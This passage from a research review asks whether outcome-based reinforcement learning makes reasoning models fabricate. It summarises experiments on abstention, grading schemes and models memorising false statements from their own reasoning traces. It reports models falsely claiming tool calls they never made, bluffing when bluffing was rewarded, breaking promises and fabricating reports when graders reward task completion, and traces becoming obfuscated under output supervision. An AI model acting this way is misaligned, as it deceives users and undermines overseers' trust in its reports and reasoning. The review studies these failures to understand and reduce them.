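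This seems to conflict with *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, which reports more false statements in traces after outcome-driven training, but both results could be right. The theorem assumes that sound reasoning leads to more right answers. That assumption is safe when an error in one step ruins the next, but less safe when a model remembers the right answer and surrounds it with invented detail. The false statements then don't lower the reward, so the theorem gives little or no reason to expect them to disappear. The theorem also concerns flawed traces as a group, so one kind of false statement could become more common while traces improved overall. False statements about running code could be one such kind, because a model might write them more often in careful solutions that check their results.

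Response length can also affect whether a sentence is reinforced. In the standard formula in *FIPO*, each response's push is divided among its tokens, so a token in a long response gets a smaller push than one in a short response. Suppose the correct response containing the Python sentence is 1,000 tokens long and the three failed ones are 3,000 tokens each. The three failures together then offset only a third of the push from the correct response, so a sentence that would have had an average advantage of zero becomes more common. This applies only to some versions of GRPO. Bottman and Oblomkov avoid the problem by averaging over all the tokens in a batch of responses.

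If a false statement is equally common in correct and failed responses, training has no consistent effect on it. By chance, it will appear more often in the correct responses of some groups and less often in those of others, so its frequency can drift in either direction. Drift could explain how false statements left over from pretraining survive, but it is a poor explanation for a consistent increase across many models. Longer traces explain such an increase better. If a fixed share of sentences in a trace is false, a longer trace will contain more false sentences even if training has reinforced none of them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes studies in which responses first get shorter during reinforcement learning and then longer.

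### How a false statement could get from the trace to the answer

The trace-habit explanation must also account for how unfounded statements get from the trace into the answer. The model writes its answer with the trace in front of it, so it may repeat what the trace contains. Or training may strengthen a general tendency to make unfounded statements, which then appears in answers because the same weights produce traces and answers.

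Most experiments on this kind of spillover have looked at the opposite direction. *Research note: optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* reports that when language models were trained in simple artificial environments with a penalty on some property of the output, the property also became rarer in the chain of thought, even when it was relevant to completing the task. A later paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, describes two mechanisms. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking traces too. Also, because later text depends on earlier text, a safe-looking trace can make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces such traces.

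These results show that training doesn't keep the trace and the answer separate, which makes it more plausible that a habit could spread from the trace to the answer. But they also suggest that penalties can spread the other way. A model that gets a lower score for stating an invented fact in its answer may learn to invent fewer facts in its trace too. The trace-habit explanation therefore works best for false statements that the grader doesn't catch in either place.

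A model could learn to make false claims of action in its replies without first learning to make them in its traces. In Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics experiment, for example, the reward depended on the reply's last line, which had to contain a number or "I don't know". A grader like this ignores the rest of the reply as well as the trace. If a model writes "I checked this with a calculator" just above a correct number, the sentence gets the full positive advantage, even if it is false. This is still a failure to penalize unscored text, but calling it a trace habit is slightly misleading.

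There is also evidence that reasoning can make models more honest. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested models on everyday dilemmas in which they could be honest or deceptive. Reasoning made Google's Gemini 3 Flash more honest, although the amount of reasoning made little difference. The study also interrupted traces after successive sentences and forced the model to answer. The answer had usually stopped changing long before the reasoning ended, so much of the later text can't have caused the decision. Honesty dilemmas are quite different from questions about birthdays, but this result is a reason not to assume that a trace causes everything in the answer that follows it.

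### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations predict that models fabricate more after reinforcement learning, so finding such an increase wouldn't settle the dispute. The evidence for the increase is also mixed. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, and another in which reinforcement learning often increased it even after supervised training. Tests that change one part of the training, or measure one kind of fabrication, are more informative.

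| Test | Guessing-incentive explanation | Trace-habit explanation | How strict the predictions are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give credit for abstention and leave the trace unscored | Abstention rises and guessed facts fall | False statements in traces and false claims of action continue | The rise in abstention is strict. Either view can absorb a fall in guessed facts. |
| Score the trace and keep binary grading for the answer | Abstention still falls | False statements fall in traces and then in answers | Strict only if the trace score doesn't make guessing costly |
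| Train without a trace | Abstention falls anyway | No trace habit can form | The fall in abstention is strict. It counts against trace habits as the only cause. |
| State penalties in the prompt | Abstention rises if the model has learned to follow scoring rules | Little change in false claims of action | Either view can absorb most results |
| Look for false claims of action beside correct answers | No reason for an increase if the grader only checks the answer | They persist, and increase if they accompany success | An increase is strict evidence that guessing incentives aren't the only cause |
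| Check whether the same falsehood appears first in the trace | Possible, since the model may draft its guess there | Expected if answers copy from traces | Either view can absorb it |

Giving credit for abstention is the most demanding test of the guessing-incentive explanation. Suppose a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. Under binary grading, the model learns nothing from this group. If wrong answers lose a point, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73, as much as a correct answer got in the original example. If the model still abstained in some responses but abstention didn't rise under this reward, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. A fall in guessed facts is less informative, because a model that answers fewer questions has fewer chances to be wrong. It would be more useful to know whether the answers it still gives contain fewer false claims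 of action, because the guessing-incentive explanation doesn't predict that they would.

Scoring the trace while keeping the answer's grade binary is harder to interpret than this test, because a penalty on the trace can also remove the incentive to guess. Suppose that, in the earlier group of two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, any response with a false statement in its trace loses half a point. If the four wrong responses state their invented facts in the trace and the other traces contain no false statements, the wrong responses now score −0.5, below the abstentions. The average advantage of answering falls to zero, the same as for abstaining. If fabrication then fell, either explanation could account for it. To separate them, an experiment would have to penalize false statements unrelated to the guess, or compare questions on which the trace score affects guesses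 and abstentions equally.

Gao and colleagues trained two models on short factual questions with no chain of thought and at most 64 tokens per response. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 32.5% of test questions when told that it could. After training with binary rewards, it never abstained. Its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Abstention also fell to zero on three other question sets not used in training, including one on biomedicine. Because the models were trained without a trace, a trace habit can't explain this loss of abstention.

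A model that stops abstaining doesn't always make more errors, though. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B also stopped abstaining in the same experiment, but its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it got many more questions right. It had initially abstained on only 6.0% of questions. Abstention is therefore a better measure for testing the guessing-incentive explanation than the overall error rate, which also depends on how much accuracy improves.

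In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic-puzzle experiment, too, unfounded answers can't come from a preceding trace, because the models give a verdict first and justify it afterwards. When the reward for claiming without proof that a statement follows was high enough, the models learned to claim it almost every time. To test whether they still represented the truth internally, Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They fitted it before training and applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff. Given a random true case and a random false one, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time, even though the models' internal activity had shifted towards the answer they now gave. This fits the idea that rewards can change what a model answers without erasing what it represents. However, this experiment deliberately rewarded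 bluffing, which is a stronger incentive than binary grading gives to a long-shot guess.

Stating penalties in the prompt is a weaker test because the guessing-incentive explanation can fit either result. If a model abstains more when the prompt mentions a penalty, it may have learned to pursue whatever earns points. If it doesn't, binary grading may have given it a fixed habit of answering. The trace-habit explanation can also fit both results, because a warning might make a model more careful in its trace. Comparing the same model at different stages of training would make the test more informative.

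*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind, but it changes the model's beliefs about its grader instead of the prompt. In one version, the model believes that the grader rewards completing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty. In the other, it believes that the grader rewards honesty while leadership demands completing the task. A model from early in reinforcement learning broke an explicit promise 40% of the time in the first version and 24% in the second. The gap was much larger for a model from late in training, whose rate fell to 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A separate test of whether the models would fabricate reports showed a similar pattern.

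A fabricated report is close to a false claim of action, so this result suggests that incentives can affect such claims too. The model's behaviour depended on whether it believed dishonesty would earn a reward, and the grading of abstentions played no part. The result therefore supports a broader incentive explanation than the one Kalai and colleagues give.

The last test in the table is the easiest to misread, because both explanations allow a false claim to appear in the trace and again in the answer. If a model invents a dissertation title in its trace and repeats it in its answer, the trace may have caused the false answer, but a model that has learned to guess would also write its guess in the trace while working towards an answer. It is more informative when a model writes in its trace that it doesn't know and then answers confidently, because it can't have copied that confidence from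 the trace. The guessing-incentive explanation predicts that this will sometimes happen, since the grader rewards the answer and gives no credit for the admission. The trace-habit explanation could account for it only if the habit had already spread to the answers.

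## Training experiments: abstention before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues showed that binary rewards can eliminate abstention on short factual questions when the model writes no trace. Reasoning models do write traces, and users also ask them unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained models to reason about mathematics and measured how often the models still abstained on such questions. They then repeated the training, this time giving credit for abstaining on some problems but still not scoring the trace. This comes close to the most demanding test of the guessing-incentive explanation.

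### Abstention on unanswerable problems

Song and colleagues trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were base models, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems mostly from mathematics competitions. They set aside 300 for evaluation and trained on the other 40,007.

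The experiments used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. This version sampled one response per problem and compared its score with the score a second network predicted. Each run had 200 steps of 1,024 responses, or about five passes through the problems. Grading of the final answer was binary. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so the models were explicitly allowed to abstain, though abstaining never earned a reward.

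To make unanswerable problems, Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini alter DeepScaleR problems in one of five ways:

- Delete key information. A sponsor pledges $10 for the first kilometre of a race and doubles the amount for each kilometre after that, but the problem no longer gives the length of the race.
- Make key information vague, for example by changing "20 white pebbles" to "more than 20 white pebbles".
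- Add an unrealistic condition, such as a machine that produces 30 cans every 0 minutes.
- Ask about something that isn't in the problem. Three named children share some marbles, and the question is how many a fourth child has.
- Remove the question itself.

They tested the models on 246 of these problems, which people had checked. They also used two existing datasets, taking 600 human-labelled unanswerable word problems from UMWP and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located.

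Abstention fell for every model on every test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. Nine of the twelve rates after training (four models on three tests) were 2% or lower.

Song and colleagues call this loss the hallucination tax and report a relative drop of more than 80% in some cases. Before reinforcement learning, the models' average abstention rates across the three tests were only between 0 and 20%, so they already answered at least four in five unanswerable questions. Reinforcement learning removed most of this abstention, but it can't be the main reason the models answered unanswerable questions, because they were already answering most of them.

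Song and colleagues' counting method probably lowered all the measured abstention rates, because a response counted as an abstention only if "I don't know" was in the box that mathematical models use for a final answer. A model that explained what was missing and then boxed a number counted as answering. This could help explain the low starting rates, but it doesn't explain the fall well, since training should, if anything, make a model better at using the box.

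The training set contained only mathematics, but abstention also fell on SelfAware's factual questions. The models therefore generalized from answerable math problems to unanswerable questions on other subjects, as the guessing-incentive explanation requires. Abstention rates before training were too low to show whether the effect was weaker on questions less similar to the training problems.

### Restoring abstention

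In the second set of runs, Song and colleagues replaced part of the training data with unanswerable problems, for which "I don't know" received a reward of 1 and any other response received 0. The reward for answerable problems did not change, so abstaining on a hard but solvable problem still received no reward.

The table gives abstention rates after ordinary training and after training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable.

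| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | Altered DeepScaleR problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

Three of the models ended up abstaining far more than they had before any reinforcement learning, so the change did much more than restore the abstention they had lost. The drops in accuracy were mostly small. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90% to 88% and its Instruct version from 90% to 85%. On MATH-500, the three Qwen models' accuracy didn't change. The biggest drops were on AMC23, where the four models lost 3 to 10 percentage points, but that test has only 40 problems, so 10 points is four problems.

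Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 81% of UMWP's unanswerable word problems and still solved 88% of GSM8K's answerable ones, so it could tell them apart fairly well and wasn't writing "I don't know" to everything. There is no such check for factual questions, because all five tests with answerable questions are mathematical or scientific. A model that had learned to abstain on any question that didn't look like mathematics would also score close to 100% on SelfAware. Song and colleagues interpret the SelfAware result as models recognizing the limits of their knowledge. They may be right, but they would need to show that the same models still answer ordinary factual questions.

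### How many unanswerable problems it takes

Song and colleagues also trained with 1%, 30% and 50% unanswerable problems. At 1%, abstention stayed about as low as with none. At 30% and 50%, Qwen2.5-7B reached about 95%. The 1.5B model, which had barely responded at 10%, jumped to about 90% at 30%. (Their account of the learning curves doesn't quite match their final results. It puts Llama at 20–25% without any unanswerable problems, where the final results show almost none.)

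The share of unanswerable problems in training affects whether abstaining earns more reward than answering. Suppose a share u of the problems are unanswerable, the model can't tell which, and it solves an answerable problem with probability p. On average, answering earns (1 − u)p and abstaining earns u, so abstaining is better whenever p is below u/(1 − u).

| Share of unanswerable problems | Abstaining pays if the chance of solving an answerable problem is below |
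|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

When 10% of training problems are unanswerable, a model that cannot spot them should abstain only on problems it would almost certainly fail. At 50%, it would do at least as well by abstaining on everything. Real models can spot many unanswerable problems, so they should abstain more selectively than this, but the calculation may explain why larger shares of these problems reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the answerable tests fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems in training to 45% when half were unanswerable, and Llama's fell from 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53% throughout.

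Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar spillover in code. When they rewarded finding a bug at three times the break-even rate, two small models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

The 1.5B model may have failed with 10% unanswerable problems because it abstained too rarely to be rewarded for it often. With 1,024 responses per step, about 100 are on unanswerable problems. If the model abstains on 1% of those, it gets roughly one reward for abstaining per step. Raising the share of unanswerable problems to 30% triples its opportunities to earn that reward, and each reward makes it more likely to abstain again. The speed of learning partly fits this explanation, since the two instruction-tuned models often reached their final level within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. But Song and colleagues didn't test it, and a small model may also be worse at noticing that a problem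 can't be solved.

### What the recovery says about the cause

The grader scored only the final answer in both sets of runs, yet abstention came back in three of the four models at 10% and in the fourth at 30%. This is evidence against the explanation that models fabricate answers to unanswerable problems because of a habit in the trace that only scoring the trace could break. Under binary grading, the models would have learned nothing directly from the unanswerable problems, so the credit for abstaining caused the recovery.

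This is good evidence that the answer reward controls abstention on problems like these, but weaker evidence about what causes fabrication. Rewarding almost any behaviour will produce more of it, so a reward for "I don't know" could raise abstention even if something other than the answer reward originally caused the fabrication.

The recovery is also consistent with the trace playing a role. Song and colleagues give an example in which someone erases one number from a set of consecutive positive integers, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem says that the integers start at 1, but the models were given a version without that information. The model from the ordinary run wrote in its trace that there were 18 numbers, which nothing in the problem supports, and answered 37. Erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 does give the right average, but so does erasing 7 from the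 numbers 1 to 69. The model trained with unanswerable problems concluded that it couldn't determine the starting number or how many numbers there were, and abstained.

In this example, the unsupported statement appears in the trace, before the wrong answer. Under the new reward, traces that invent a missing condition lead to answers that score 0, so training makes such traces less common even though the traces themselves aren't scored. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about false statements that accompany correct answers, which the trace-habit explanation handles best. Song and colleagues didn't measure false claims of action.

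A third possible explanation for the original fall is that reinforcement learning damages abilities it doesn't reward. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO. Its score on MATH rose from about 41% to 61%, but on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, it fell from about 49% to 35%. When they added a penalty for drifting from the original model, the TruthfulQA score stayed at 48%, but the MATH score rose only to 51%.

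When Li and colleagues then separated the two halves of the training, updates from correct responses alone lowered TruthfulQA accuracy to 38%, and updates from incorrect responses alone lowered it to 31%. They attribute the first drop to the reinforcement of faulty steps that happen to precede right answers, which is close to the trace-habit explanation. They attribute the second, larger drop to forgetting, because penalizing a failed response also penalizes its correct steps. These are interpretations of test scores, and TruthfulQA accuracy isn't the same as abstention. Still, forgetting might account for some of the loss that Song and colleagues saw, since their penalty for drift was very small. But their models can't have lost the ability to abstain, because equally long training with the other reward raised abstention well above its starting level.

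The unanswerable problems were imperfect. Two of the authors reviewed 300 altered problems from o3-mini and judged 86.93% of them correct, against 66.78% for GPT-4o. After discussing their disagreements, they reported a final Cohen's kappa of 0.519, which is moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is often hard to tell whether an altered competition problem still has an answer. If the other 13% were still solvable, the models were wrongly rewarded for abstaining on them, but when altered problems made up 10% of the training data, this would affect little more than 1% of it. The bigger limits are that the largest model had 8 billion parameters and the training covered only mathematics.

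### Invented tools after training on mathematics

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, studied a behaviour much closer to o3 inventing a laptop. They built SimpleToolHalluBench, which tests how a model responds to requests that require a particular software tool when that tool is missing. The requests cover 296 tools, from restaurant lookups to financial transactions.

In one half of the test, the model has no tools and the user asks it to use one by name. Asked to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool called get_restaurant_address, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct falsely said it had used the tool and presented a guessed address, "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA", as the result. In the other half, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

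DeepSeek-R1 judged the replies. A reply counted as a hallucination if it claimed that the missing tool existed, pretended to use it, made up a replacement, or simply answered the question. It counted as correct if it stated that the tool was unavailable, or explained how the user could call the tool if they had it. Yin and colleagues checked a sample of the judgments by hand and agreed with the vast majority.

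These rules count different behaviors as fabrication. A model that gives a plausible hour when asked the current time, without mentioning a tool, gets the same score as one that reports a tool call it never made. In the second half, actually calling the calculator also counts as fabrication, although that misuses a real tool and involves no false claim. The instructions in that half are also somewhat leading, because they explain how to call a function and present the final answer but not how to report that no suitable function exists.

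In the first experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve problems with tools, using ReCall, an existing method that rewards only the outcome. Before training, the hallucination rates were 34.8% with no tool and 54.7% with an irrelevant one. After training, they rose to 90.2% and 100%. But every training problem came with the tools needed to solve it, so admitting that a tool was missing was never the right response during training. That could explain the increase without any bad habit in the reasoning trace, and it resembles Transluce's distribution-shift hypothesis about o3.

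The second experiment rules out the explanation that training taught the model to assume tools are always available. Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model with GRPO on GSM8K's word problems, which involve no tools. As its accuracy on mathematics improved, its hallucination rates rose steadily in both halves of the tool test.

### Comparisons with larger and newer models

Yin and colleagues also compared released models with and without reasoning. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, they switched each model's thinking mode on and off. In the other rows, they compared an ordinary model with a separate reasoning model, and the reasoning model in the first row learned to reason by imitating R1.

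| Models | No tool: without → with reasoning | Irrelevant tool: without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an R1-distilled model | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (671B) | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
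| Kimi-K2 (1T) | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

All fourteen comparisons go in the same direction, including those for a model with a trillion parameters. That consistency is more convincing than any single figure, because many of the gaps are small. With 296 requests, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B is four extra replies, and the rise for Kimi-K2 with no tool is ten. The comparisons of separate models also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models in each pair can differ in other parts of their training.

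Evidence from newer models is less uniform. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks models' statements against a reference world, varied how much two models could reason. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at the high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum, and most of the increase came from questions about causes, where the rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. These results count against a general rule that more reasoning means more fabrication, but they don't contradict Yin and colleagues, because the experiment didn't test missing tools.

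*Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a model to abstain on unanswerable questions and say what information is missing, reports that larger models and models with more reinforcement learning were not consistently better at abstaining.

### Why would reasoning lead to invented tools?

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, interprets the GSM8K result as an effect of the incentive to guess. Because declining earns nothing, the model learns always to produce a number, and it later answers requests it should decline. On this view, the learned behavior has nothing to do with tools.

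The incentive to guess could well explain part of the increase, since the judge counts plain guesses as hallucinations. It's less clear that it explains why a model would report a tool call that never happened, because a model that had only learned to always answer could make up an address without also claiming a tool call. Separate rates for guesses and for false claims of action would help a lot, because if the incentive to guess is the cause, the increase should be mainly in guesses.

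The comparison between thinking on and thinking off is harder to explain on Ravikumar's reading. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate with an irrelevant tool rises from 36.2% to 56.8% when it thinks first. The model has the same weights and the same training rewards in both conditions, so a difference in rewards can't directly explain the increase. The guessing incentive could still explain it if Qwen's developers applied outcome rewards mostly to responses with a reasoning trace, and the model therefore learned to commit to an answer more firmly when thinking. The comparison can't confirm or rule out this possibility.

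The trace-habit explanation predicts the effect more naturally, because the model can plan a tool call in its trace, imagine the result and carry it into the reply only when thinking is on. But the same prediction follows if traces give a model more room to reach a false conclusion, even if no reward encouraged the habit. One could test this by asking a model to think step by step before it has had any outcome-based reinforcement learning. If invented tools became more common even then, rewards wouldn't be necessary for the effect.

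The R1-distilled model, which learned its reasoning by imitating R1's traces, had a hallucination rate with no tool more than double that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This shows that a model can pick up the behaviour without being rewarded for it directly. Outcome rewards could still be an indirect cause if they shaped R1's traces and the smaller model copied the result.

Yin and colleagues report that, in controlled comparisons, the increase in invented tools was tied most closely to reasoning itself and less to reinforcement learning in general, and that a broad decline in following instructions didn't explain it. If so, binary grading alone is not enough to make models invent tools. Gao and colleagues found nearly the reverse for guessed facts, where binary rewards removed abstention even when the model wrote no reasoning trace. The simplest explanation for both results is that different kinds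 of fabrication have partly different causes.

Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. After training on GSM8K, the model's internal activity on mathematics problems stayed very similar to the original model's, with a similarity score above 0.9 out of 1. On tool requests, the score dropped below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. This suggests that training on one subject disturbed how the model handled another, which is closer to the forgetting described by Li and colleagues than to either main explanation. However, the ReCall model's activity shifted by similar amounts on tool problems and mathematics, so a model can invent tools without a lopsided shift. A classifier that used the model's activity to distinguish hallucinated replies from correct ones did best in the late layers, at a little over 64%, where chance is 50%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't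 have a complete causal account.

To reduce these fabrications, Yin and colleagues first told the ReCall model not to use tools that it hadn't been given. The rate of fabricated tool calls when no tool was available fell from 90.2% to 87.5%. They then tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. Some pairs set an honest admission that a tool was missing against a fabricated tool call, and in others the tool was available and using it was the better response. The rate fell to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool problems also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Song and colleagues got a larger improvement on mathematics with a smaller loss of performance, but the methods and tasks differ too much to say why. Yin and colleagues didn't try adding requests with missing tools to the reinforcement learning itself, which would be the closest equivalent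 of Song and colleagues' repair and a good test of whether an answer reward can also remove false claims of action.

### When a model learns its own false statements

The experiments described so far measure only the models' replies. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tracked individual false statements from the models' reasoning traces through the rest of training. They used GRPO to train six open models with up to 30 billion parameters on questions about general knowledge or about a set of stories and articles, with a reward that depended on the final answer.

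Atmakuru and Goyal illustrate the idea with a question whose answer is Mount Everest. A model might suggest in its trace that Everest is in Arizona, then drop the idea and answer correctly. The reward reinforces the whole response, including the false claim about Arizona. To test whether this has a lasting effect on the model, they extracted false statements from the traces of correct responses and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of four options. They then compared how often the model chose the false statement before and after the point in training when it produced the response.

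On average, the models picked the false statements 4.83 percentage points more often after training. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the change was 0.17 points. Whether the model had retracted the statement in its trace made almost no difference. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, which is consistent with standard GRPO reinforcing rare correct answers more strongly.

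This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that outcome rewards can teach a model false statements from its own reasoning trace. It doesn't show that training makes models believe more false things overall, because Atmakuru and Goyal chose to track statements from correct responses, and training makes false statements in failed responses less likely. They also caution that a model that picks a false option on a multiple-choice test won't necessarily volunteer it in conversation, though the model also became more likely to write the statements itself.

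They also found that after a reward had reinforced a false statement, the model became less likely to abstain when asked about it, by 7.23% on average. So a trace habit may contribute to the loss of abstention that the guessing-incentive explanation attributes to grading. The two causes are hard to separate here, because a grader that gives credit only for correct answers discourages abstention in the same runs.

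## Training experiments: giving credit for abstention or penalizing errors

Song and colleagues gave credit for abstaining, but only on unanswerable problems. Other researchers have also changed how ordinary questions are graded, usually without scoring the reasoning trace. If binary grading makes models guess, they should guess less under the new grading, even though it still doesn't penalize false statements in their traces.

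### Three-level rewards

A three-level reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two models under this reward and under a binary one. The binary reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which has the same effect in GRPO as 1 and 0. Both rewards depend only on the final answer or abstention, not on the steps in the trace.

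The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory. The abstention rates are 100% minus the correct and wrong rates.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
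| | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Binary training nearly eliminated abstention, as it did in Gao and colleagues' runs, and raised the share of wrong answers by about ten points. The three-level reward cut wrong answers to well under half their starting level. It also lowered the share of correct answers by about one point for Llama and four for Qwen, leaving them six and ten points below the results of binary training. For each model, both runs used the same algorithm and starting model, so this is strong evidence that binary grading suppresses abstention and that reinforcement learning doesn't suppress it under every reward.

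The models also chose fairly well when to abstain. After binary training, Llama answered every question and got 36.7% right. After three-level training, it answered 51.5% of them. If it had chosen which questions to answer at random, about 19% of all its responses would have been correct, but 31% were. At least for short factual questions, this counts against the claim in *Incentives or Ontology?* that a model can't detect when it has no basis for an answer.

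The pattern was similar when the models had access to retrieved documents. Llama got 47.7% of questions wrong after binary training and 18.8% after three-level training, while its correct answers fell from 52.2% to 44.4%.

### How models learn to abstain too much

Gao and colleagues tested the same three-level reward on models that wrote no reasoning trace and found a much larger downside. The table shows their results on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions, with their own adaptive reward in the last column.

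| Model | Response | Before training | Binary | Three-level | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct | 38.7% | 56.3% | 34.9% | 42.7% |
| | Wrong | 55.3% | 43.7% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| | Abstained | 6.0% | 0.0% | 53.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct | 23.0% | 37.0% | 11.9% | 26.3% |
| | Wrong | 44.5% | 63.0% | 5.1% | 24.2% |
| | Abstained | 32.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 49.5% |

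Under the three-level reward, Qwen lost nearly half of its correct answers. Abstention also increased on other tasks. On BBH, a varied set of reasoning problems, Llama's abstention rate rose from 2.1% to 28.1% and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap and trace it to groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Before training, they sampled eight responses per question from each model. Most of the groups from which a model could learn anything about abstaining were of this kind.

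In such a group, abstaining always has a positive advantage, like the +1.73 in the earlier example with six wrong answers and two abstentions. Reducing the reward for abstaining doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. If an abstention scored −0.9 instead of 0, and an error scored −1 as before, the abstention's advantage would still be +1.73.

Each of these updates makes sense for its own question, since the model was wrong every time it tried to answer. But the model also learns to abstain on questions it could have answered. As it abstains more, it gives fewer of the correct answers that might counteract the trend. With the smallest of three batch sizes that Gao and colleagues tried, the model quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning.

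Qwen avoided this trap in Wei and colleagues' experiments. After three-level training, it abstained on about half of NaturalQuestions and kept most of its correct answers. They also found that abstention became rarer during training in groups with at least one correct answer. But one correct answer doesn't always discourage abstaining, because an abstention scores 0 and so has a negative advantage only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones.

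Gao and colleagues' adaptive reward is designed to avoid the trap. If any response in the group is correct, correct answers score +1 and everything else scores −1, as in binary grading. If none is correct, abstentions score +1 and errors −1. This makes guessing worthwhile at lower confidence than under the fixed reward. Suppose the other seven responses in a group all attempt an answer, each with probability p of being right. An abstention scores +1 only if all seven are wrong, so answering has the higher expected score when p is greater than (1 − p)⁷, which is true above about 20% confidence. The threshold under the fixed reward is 50%.

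They also split the training into two stages. In the first, half the questions used binary grading and half used the adaptive reward, so that the model would keep trying to answer but still sometimes abstain. In the second, all the questions used the adaptive reward. Llama got 50.6% right and 31.4% wrong without the second stage, and 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong with the adaptive reward throughout. It did better overall with both stages, but every version that reduced errors further also got fewer questions right.

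The choice of training questions also mattered. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Nearly every training group contained a correct answer, so the adaptive reward almost never gave credit for abstaining. A better grading scheme therefore won't teach a model to abstain if its training questions are too easy.

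### How much should an abstention earn?

If a correct answer earns 1, an error loses 1 and abstaining earns r, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied r for two small models on questions from medical entrance exams, each with four possible answers plus "I don't know". The models also wrote out their reasoning, which was scored only for following the required format.

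| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41% |

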